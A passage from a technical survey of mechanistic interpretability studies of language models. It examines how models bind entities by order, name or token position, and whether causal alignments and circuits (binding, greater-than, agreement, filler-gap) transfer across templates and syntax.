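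This separates the label from the name, but not from the token position, because all the first names come from one position and all the second names from another. In a transfer test, Feng and Steinhardt removed the labels from passages with three pairs and inserted labels from other tasks. Labels from a task that lists all the names before any of the attributes gave 87% accuracy. For comparison, labels from the same task gave 88%, and guessing would give 33%. The names and attributes are spaced quite differently in the task that lists names first, so the labels probably don't encode exact token positions. Accuracy was only 47% with labels from a task whose attributes are several tokens long, but that task also differs in other ways, so attribute length may not be the cause.

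*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) applies a similar swap at the question. It estimates the labels for the first and second pair on half of the entities and tests them on the other half, so a successful swap can't depend on the names used for the estimate. But with only two pairs, order still can't be separated from token position unless the spacing varies.

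### A direction for order

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) looks directly for list order in the model's internal states. Each prompt lists seven objects and the box that holds each one, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, then asks what one box contains. Related datasets replace the boxes with people and use one-token names and objects. Dai and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the states at the box label in the question. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the boxes line up along one direction in the order of the list.

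Moving the state along this direction changes the answer. For Box Z, one step turned "coffee" into "stone", and two gave "map". Three steps still gave "map", and four gave "string", which skips an object. Dai and colleagues say this happens because each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

In a fixed list, this direction could just as well represent token position as order. Dai and colleagues therefore put filler such as "I see that" before the list. The value along the direction had a strong rank correlation with order and almost none with the length of the filler. They also repeated a fixed clause, such as "the PC is in Box Z", so that the second distinct box in one list had the same token position as the third in another. The boxes' values along the direction still followed their order.

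These are some of the best controls for token position in this literature, and they use only single-token names. But they show only what the direction encodes. The experiments that changed the model's answers used the standard lists, so the causal evidence still comes from a fixed layout. Adding filler before the list also doesn't change the distance from the question to each box.

The direction seems to record the order of mention more than the binding. The values for the coffee and Box Z correlated strongly even when the two were described only as "scattered around". Calling the direction a variable for "what is in the box" would therefore describe a narrower concept than the one the model encodes.

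### Pointers in stories with two characters

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. They propose that the model assigns order labels to the characters, containers and drinks, and uses these labels in what they call a lookback. The model places one copy of a label next to information it may need later and another at the token that will need it. Attention then matches the copies and retrieves the information.

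Prakash and colleagues patched the last token in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, from a source prompt into a base prompt. In one example, the answer to the base prompt is "coffee", the second drink in the story. The source prompt reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks. Its answer is "tea", the first drink. Patching after layer 56 changed the output to "tea", so the patch moved the finished answer. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is the first drink in the base prompt but the answer to neither prompt. A pointer to "the first drink" predicts this result, whereas a pointer to the character's name would have left the output as "coffee".

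Another test keeps the words constant by using a source with the same two story sentences in reverse order. The patch replaces each drink's state with the state of the same word in the source, so the state of "beer", for example, now comes from a story in which it was second. In layers 33 to 38, this switches the answer to the other drink.

Both tests separate order from the words very well, but not from token position, because the stories follow a fixed template and the interventions treat each name and drink as one token. Having only two characters causes a further ambiguity. When the story says that one character can see the other, the model retrieves extra information, which Prakash and colleagues think is the observed character's order label. They acknowledge that two-character stories can't settle this, because the observed character is always also the other character.

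### Longer lists reveal the use of names

Short lists can hide a mechanism even if the swaps are well designed. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and built pairs for which three kinds of pointer predict different answers. For example, in the base, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

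| Mechanism | What the pointer takes from the source | Answer in the base |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The name in the question, Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word to retrieve, pie | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | – | tea |

"Positional" here refers to the order of the groups, not token positions. The reflexive mechanism is needed because information flows only from left to right. If the question is "Who loves pie?", the model has to retrieve "Ann", but the column for "Ann" can't contain anything about "pie", which comes later.

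A reflexive pointer could be confused with the finished answer, since both predict "pie". To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the source's answer with a word that doesn't occur in the base, such as "cod". When they patched the same layer as before, the model didn't output "cod", which is consistent with a pointer whose target is missing from the base. When they patched one layer later, the model did output "cod", because by then the state contained the answer itself.

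In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, order almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, order accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one that order pointed to. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

They combined the three mechanisms in one causal model, which gives the answer from group i the score:

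Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref · 1[i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P's position in the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of only one group, by an amount that depends on the group.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared each predictive model's probabilities with those of the patched language model, on a scale where 1 means identical. The combined model scored 0.95 on average. A model with only a precise order pointer scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). When the question asked for the last word of a group, leaving the lexical term out of the combined model lowered its score from 0.94 to 0.75.

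In a list of two, every entity is either first or last, and order has the most influence in those positions. Studies with two or three entities could therefore find clear evidence that the model uses order but miss its use of names, even with single-token words and careful swaps.

A longer list also contains more tokens, so the researchers padded shorter lists to the same length with sentences that mention no entities. The results stayed close to those without padding, so the number of entities matters more than the length of the text. The researchers also added up to 500 tokens of filler between groups. The mix of mechanisms was stable at first, but as the filler grew, the lexical mechanism weakened and the order signal became less precise. At a total of 10,000 tokens, the order signal had almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

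The design clearly separates order from names but gives less direct evidence about token position. In the middle of the list, the signal is so imprecise that an approximate order and an approximate token position would predict nearly the same group. Patching from a heavily padded source into an unpadded base would distinguish the two, as in the third row of the first table.

### Two entities at one token

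Knowing an entity's place in the list may still not be enough to isolate it. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that a single token can carry information about two entities. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that describe eight characters, each in four sentences that imply a trait such as "patient" or "brave". Their probe reads the model's state at the end of each sentence. It has several sets of weights, called slots, and learns a rule for choosing among them.

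One slot came to predict the trait of the character the text was describing, and another predicted the trait of the previous character. The two slots' weights were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so the two kinds of information lie in different directions. Patching the whole vector at the second character's token may therefore also replace information about the first.

The slots depend on relative order. The slot that predicted the first character's trait during the second description also predicted the second character's trait during the third. Token positions vary because the descriptions are ordinary text. But every description has four sentences, so the slot could correspond to either the previous character or the previous block of four sentences. Descriptions with different numbers of sentences would distinguish these two possibilities.

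Bogdan and Lindsey also used shorter lists with one-token names and traits to test what the model does with the slots. The model uses the slot for the previous character to answer "who came after Alice?", but not to say which character is tall, even though a probe can read that answer from the same slot.

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) kept the layout completely fixed in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, a study of plural pronouns. Every entity is one token, and all prompts have the same length. Their sentences begin like "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which a model can continue with "them". The altered version replaces "sister" with "bike", or "and" with "with". They found attention heads that attend to both members of the phrase, but this attention is incomplete for "Mary and her bike".

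The positions are the same in both versions, so they can't explain that difference, and the content of the phrase must matter. But because the phrase is always in the same place, the experiment can't show whether the heads find its members by grammar, order or distance. Sentences with a second pair of people outside the phrase would be more informative.

### Keeping one-token names

Researchers can make every change in the first table while keeping one-token names. They can swap the entities and vary the filler before, between and after them. Dai and colleagues' filler and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' swaps show that this works in practice. A patch at the last token works as before, and patches at the entities need only a label for each name. The difficulty of telling position, order and name apart is therefore a good argument against a fixed layout, but a much weaker one against one-token names.

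When every word in the prompt is a single token, it is hard to tell a count of words from a count of tokens. Putting multi-token words in the filler can separate the two. For example, a phrase of three one-token words and a single rare word that the tokenizer splits into three pieces both shift the following name by three tokens, but the phrase shifts it by three words and the rare word by only one.

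Testing whether a lexical pointer contains a whole name or only its last token requires names longer than one token. If a name is a single token, like "Ann", the two are the same, so swapping such names can't distinguish the hypotheses. If two people in a list have different names that end in the same token, a pointer containing the whole name matches only one of them, while a pointer containing the last token matches both.

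In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how Qwen3-8B copies 50 one-token names, such as "Einstein", and 50 two-token names, such as "Emily Dickinson", from five templates. In one experiment, only ten neighbouring layers could read the name, and all the other layers had an unrelated token in its place. Copying generally worked better when those other layers could attend to the unrelated token than when they couldn't.

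He and colleagues conclude that early attention to the position helps later layers extract the name. This suggests that the model partly separates an entity's place from its identity. But the name is always in the same place within each template, so the model could be tracking its token position, its order or its grammatical role. To separate these possibilities for longer names, researchers would have to vary the name's place and length in the same experiment.

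## Does one causal model hold when syntax and wording change?

A causal model has a fixed list of variables and one rule for computing each. This suits sentences built from a template, because they all have the same parts. Ordinary sentences vary in how many adjectives, nested clauses and list items they contain, and some put the object first. When researchers tested their findings on new wordings, some alignments and circuits carried over almost unchanged, while others seem to differ between templates.

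### How a sentence outgrows its variables

A model needs one variable, the number (singular or plural) of the subject, to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". In "The key that the guests want is", it needs the number of "guests" for "want" while keeping the number of "key" for "is". Another clause nested inside that one would require a third variable, so no fixed list of variables covers every sentence.

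An optional adjective adds a variable to the causal model that some sentences lack, and a list adds one for every item. A researcher can reserve variables for the longest expected sentence and set the unused ones to "none", but this doesn't work for longer sentences. Moving the object to the front, as in "The bagel, I liked", keeps the same variables but changes the order in which a left-to-right language model can compute them.

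The alternative is to state the algorithm over whole sequences. In RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute, a variable is a sequence with one value per token. This line counts how often each token has occurred so far:

count = selector_width( select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <=) )

The first "select" pairs each token with every identical token, including itself. The second removes pairs in which the matching token comes later, and "selector_width" counts the pairs left for each token. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the count is 2 at the second "John" and the second "to", and 1 everywhere else. The same program produces 40 counts for a 40-token sentence.

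To test such a program, a researcher could align the count at token i with a subspace of column i, using the same subspace in every column. The number of variables would then grow with the length of the input. But if the base input has 14 tokens and the source input has 17, the researcher still has to decide which of the 17 counts should replace the one at the second "John". The researcher therefore has to define token roles for the experiment, even though the algorithm doesn't use them.

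### A tree with empty places

In their 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues reserved a place for every optional word. Their task was language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Every sentence has the same nine slots, and an empty token, ε, stands in for each missing word. "Not every" and "does not" take two tokens, so a one-word quantifier gets an extra ε and a missing negation gets two:

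| Quantifier | Adjective | Noun | Negation | Adverb | Verb | Quantifier | Adjective | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε every | ε | baker | ε ε | ε | eats | ε no | ε | bread |
| not every | sad | baker | ε ε | fairly | admits | not every | odd | idea |

Every sentence therefore has 12 tokens. BERT attends to ε, whereas it ignores ordinary padding. The researchers trained BERT on 500,000 examples in this format, so it could learn that ε adds no meaning.

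The causal model is a tree whose bottom nodes compare the two sentences word by word. Higher nodes combine these comparisons into relations between phrases, and the top node gives the answer. In a simplified, invented example, the base pair is "every baker eats" and "every angry baker eats", and the source pair is "some angry baker eats" and "some baker eats". In both pairs, the first sentence entails the second. The first sentence's noun phrase is more general than the second's in the base, but more specific in the source. Replacing the base's relation with the source's changes the question to whether "every angry baker eats" entails "every baker eats". It doesn't, so the answer should change to "neutral", even though both original pairs are entailments.

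Geiger and colleagues tested the tree's 14 inner nodes one at a time. For each node, they tried 11 layers of BERT and a few columns, mainly those for the words below the node and the special markers. They ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. They looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap worked in both directions and at least one swap should change the answer. This is stricter than average accuracy, because a single failed swap between two examples prevents them from being in the same set.

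For almost every node, BERT had such a set covering a significant share of the examples. The tree therefore describes BERT on part of the data, and possibly on a different part for each node. The sets were much smaller for an LSTM, an older type of network, which got 46.3% of the test questions right, compared with BERT's 88.5%.

The implications for ordinary sentences are less clear. The best location for the relation between the two object phrases was layer 4, in the column of the first sentence's object adjective. "Every baker eats no bread" has no object adjective, so that column exists only because an ε fills it. Without the ε, BERT would have to keep the relation somewhere else. The training data also included labelled pairs of phrases for the tree's inner nodes, and without these pairs, test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The match to the tree may partly come from this training.

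### Why a score can fall on new sentences

Suppose an alignment has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90% on the original sentences and 40% on new ones. The model may solve the new sentences in another way. It may use the same variable but keep it at another token, in another layer or along another direction. Or the model may work exactly as before while the researcher's code reads the wrong token. If the model still answers correctly, further tests can help separate these cases:

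| Test on the new sentences | The mechanism changed | The mechanism moved | Only the measurement broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old subspace at the old token number | Low | Low | Low |
| Old subspace at the token with the same role | Low | Low | High |
| Old subspace elsewhere, or a newly trained subspace | Low | High | High |

The last test is the least reliable, because training can find a subspace that steers the model even where the model has no such mechanism. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) checked this in *CausalGym* by replacing the correct next words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" and "give". On the real tasks, distributed alignment search (DAS) had by far the largest effect in Pythia-6.9B, 9.95 on a log scale, compared with 3.42 for a linear probe. After subtracting the effect on arbitrary words, DAS scored 2.48, below the probe's 3.79. A subspace that also works on sentences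 unlike those used to train it is much better evidence of a mechanism.

### Matching parts of sentences across constructions

The templates in CausalGym divide each sentence into regions, such as the subject, the preposition and the verb. The base and the source can differ in token count, so Arora and colleagues match each region at its last token. This works within a template because both sentences have the same regions. They left out two sets of sentences with clauses nested in the middle of other clauses, because they couldn't make pairs of grammatical sentences from them. The number of variables grows in sentences of this kind.

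A variable can also pass through words that other sentences lack. One task uses sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can continue with "any" because of the "No". In Pythia-1B, information about the negation moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers, and then to "landed". "No athlete landed" contains neither "that" nor "has", so the information would have to take another route.

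Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, matched regions across seven constructions. In all of them, a phrase (the filler) comes early and leaves a gap later on. "I know who the man liked" can end there, because "who" is already the object. "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". They fitted all seven constructions into one row of slots: an opening, the filler, a linking word, an article, a noun and a verb. The opening and the linking word can be missing. Four of the constructions look like this:

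| Construction | With a gap | Next word | Without a gap | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked | (full stop) | I know that the man liked | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | (full stop) | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |

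For each slot and layer, Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to train a single direction on some constructions, then tested it on others. For example, the source could be "I wonder who the man liked" and the base "It was clear that the man liked". If the swap transfers the gap, the model should become more likely to end the sentence and less likely to add "the boy". They measured the effect as:

effect = ln( P(old)/P(new) · P′(new)/P′(old) )

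P is the probability before the swap and P′ is the probability after it. "Old" is the base's next token, and "new" is the one the swap should produce. If the old token is four times as likely as the new one before the swap, and the new one is four times as likely as the old one afterwards, the effect is ln 16, or 2.8. But if the old token goes from 1,000 times as likely as the new one to 10 times as likely, the effect is ln 100, or 4.6, even though the old token is still more likely. A large effect therefore doesn't guarantee a high IIA.

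The directions transferred to constructions outside their training data. In one-clause sentences, the effect was significantly larger at every slot than in two controls, subject-verb agreement and a task about verbs with and without objects. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things, although whether a filler is a person or a thing isn't supposed to affect the structure of the sentence. Transfer tended to be somewhat better from common constructions and greater to rare ones. The construction that moves an object to the front is rare but received little transfer, perhaps because it shares few features with the common constructions.

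Adding a clause weakened transfer more. Boguraev and colleagues took directions trained on one-clause sentences and applied them to sentences like "I know who the woman said that the man liked". The directions still worked at the filler, the first article and the first noun, which a left-to-right model processes before any sign of a second clause. The effect dropped at the first verb, then gradually recovered and was clearly above chance at the last verb. Directions trained on two-clause sentences generally had strong effects there. The model may therefore track the gap throughout the sentence but use a different direction in the middle, although the evidence for this depends on newly trained directions.

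Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, ran a similar test on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained on about 100 million words. They used only one-token words and two constructions, questions and fronted objects. Their results also suggest a shared mechanism, but it varies with both the words and the construction. Neither study used natural text. Boguraev and colleagues would like to, but say it is hard because the method needs matched pairs.

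### New wording in the Alpaca study

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) changes the wording around a task in its tests but keeps the causal model's variables the same. The task is for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, to say yes only if a price lies between two limits. Every amount has one digit before the decimal point and two after it, so corresponding tokens fall at the same positions in all the original prompts.

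One of the two best hypotheses has two true-or-false variables, whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. It reached an IIA of 86%, about the same as the model's accuracy on the task, while a random subspace would score about 50%. A hypothesis based on the midpoint between the limits reached only 70%. Wu and colleagues then tested the learned alignment on changed prompts:

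| Change to the prompt | Task accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation with the original scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 86% | 1.00 |
| An irrelevant sentence in front | 84% | 83% | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 83% | 0.87 |

The correlation compares the scores at all tested tokens and layers. The best score alone could stay high even if the variables had moved to another token. The correlation was 0.99, so the variables seem to have stayed at the same tokens relative to the price. Wu and colleagues obtained the irrelevant text from GPT-4. It consisted of 20 short sentences, mostly nonsense about animals.

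They don't explain how they matched the positions after adding this text. They searched only from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. This part is the same with or without the extra sentence, so counting from the end would be enough to match the positions.

With "True" and "False", the scores differed most at the last token in the top three layers tested. Leaving out those scores raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. The model probably makes the same comparison in both versions and turns the result into a different word near the end.

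In another test, an alignment for the lower limit alone was trained on prompts with the limits 5.49 and 8.49, then applied to prompts with 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 94% on the first set and 95% on the second. The same search also found alignments with an IIA of up to 69% in a network with random weights, but the transfer tests showed that these were false, since the IIA fell to 0% in every one.

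This is good evidence that the alignment doesn't depend on the absolute position or the exact limits. But every prompt has a lower limit, an upper limit and a price, in that order. Giving the upper limit first would test whether the model assigns the two variables by meaning or by order. Allowing two separate price ranges would be a larger change, since the causal model would need more variables.

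### Where the greater-than circuit works and where it doesn't

Hanna and colleagues tried their circuit for comparing years on other prompts with the same kind of two-digit answer. In the first three rows below, the percentage is the share of the model's performance that the circuit kept on its own. The start year varies in the experiment, but the table uses 1732:

| Prompt | GPT-2's answer | Circuit used |
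|---|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Above 32, correct | Original circuit, 98.8% |
| "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | Above 32, correct | Original circuit, 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Above 32, correct | Original circuit, 67.8%, or 90.3% with extra parts |
| "The [noun] ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Above 32, wrong | Original circuit |
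| "1732 is smaller than 17" | 32, wrong | Other heads and MLPs |

For the number sequence, GPT-2 uses the whole original circuit plus one more MLP and two more attention heads. A researcher who tested only the original circuit would see a score of 67.8% and couldn't tell whether the circuit was missing parts or worked on only some of the sequences.

When the prompt gives the end year first, GPT-2 uses the same mechanism even though the correct answer changes. A causal model that always picks a later year still describes GPT-2, but one that solves the task correctly does not. Many researchers discard wrong answers before testing, which would hide this result. In the last prompt, by contrast, the greater-than circuit would give a correct answer, but GPT-2 doesn't use it.

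List length also affects GPT-2's predictions. Hanna and colleagues gave the model random years from the same century, such as "1745, 1712, 1738, 17", where any ending is possible. After short lists, it mostly predicted a number larger than the last one. It predicted smaller numbers more often as the lists grew, and did so about half the time when the list contained 20 years. GPT-2 uses the greater-than circuit here as well, but a causal model with a single start year has no variable that could explain the effect of length.

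### One circuit for agreement, or several?

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that a mechanism survives changes in syntax. Yao and colleagues searched for an agreement circuit in Pythia-1B using sentences like "The key to the cabinet", in which every noun and verb is one token. At the end of training, just 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the information about the subject's number.

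To test whether a part of the network controls the verb, they define a gap G, the log probability of the base's verb minus that of the source's verb, averaged over many pairs. They then patch that part from the source into the base:

sufficiency = (G_base − G_patched) / (G_base − G_source)

If G is 3.5 on the base and −3.5 on the source, a patch that moves G halfway, to 0, has a sufficiency of 50%. They also replace the same part with its average value to measure how much of the preference for the correct verb disappears. For other templates, they compute new averages from those templates' sentences. Otherwise the score might drop only because the old averages don't fit the new sentences.

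The small circuit also worked in sentences with a relative clause between the subject and verb, sentences with nothing between them, and real sentences from Wikipedia. These sentences vary much more than rewordings of a template, but agreement is a favourable case because the subject's number is enough to choose the verb form in all of them.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 small. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences from different templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none between groups. Circuits for identifying indirect objects and comparing years also depended on the template, both in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, they argue that a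 complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find.

The two studies used different models and measured different things. Yao and colleagues tested whether one circuit still controls the answer, whereas Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared lists of edges. Such lists can vary a lot even for one task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports on 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small with different search settings, all for the task of comparing years. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 7 in more than 80% of the circuits.

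A comparison between templates therefore needs a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides one for models that rate text. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for an original and a reworded instruction shared 74.9% of their edges on a language-inference task. Circuits from two halves of the data shared 65–70%, and random circuits shared less than 5%, so rewording the instruction made no more difference than drawing new examples. In the agreement study, the large overlap within each group of templates is a similar baseline, and it makes chance variation unlikely to explain the near-zero overlap between the groups.

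Other comparisons fall between these extremes. In *Query Circuits* (2025), circuits for one indirect-object sentence and its paraphrases shared 66 edges, with a budget of 500 edges per circuit. That suggests a shared core, but most edges in each circuit lie outside it. Even a shared component may work differently across prompts, as with the head in GPT-2 small that receives different signals for the two name orders. In Gemma-2-2B, Franco and colleagues found that representative circuits for two templates shared only some of their signals.

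For the two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small, running one group's circuit on the other group's sentences would be a more direct test than comparing edges. Researchers could also swap the subject's number between the groups, using a direction trained on only one of them. If the swap changed the verb as predicted, the two groups would represent the subject's number in a compatible way, even if their circuits shared no edges.
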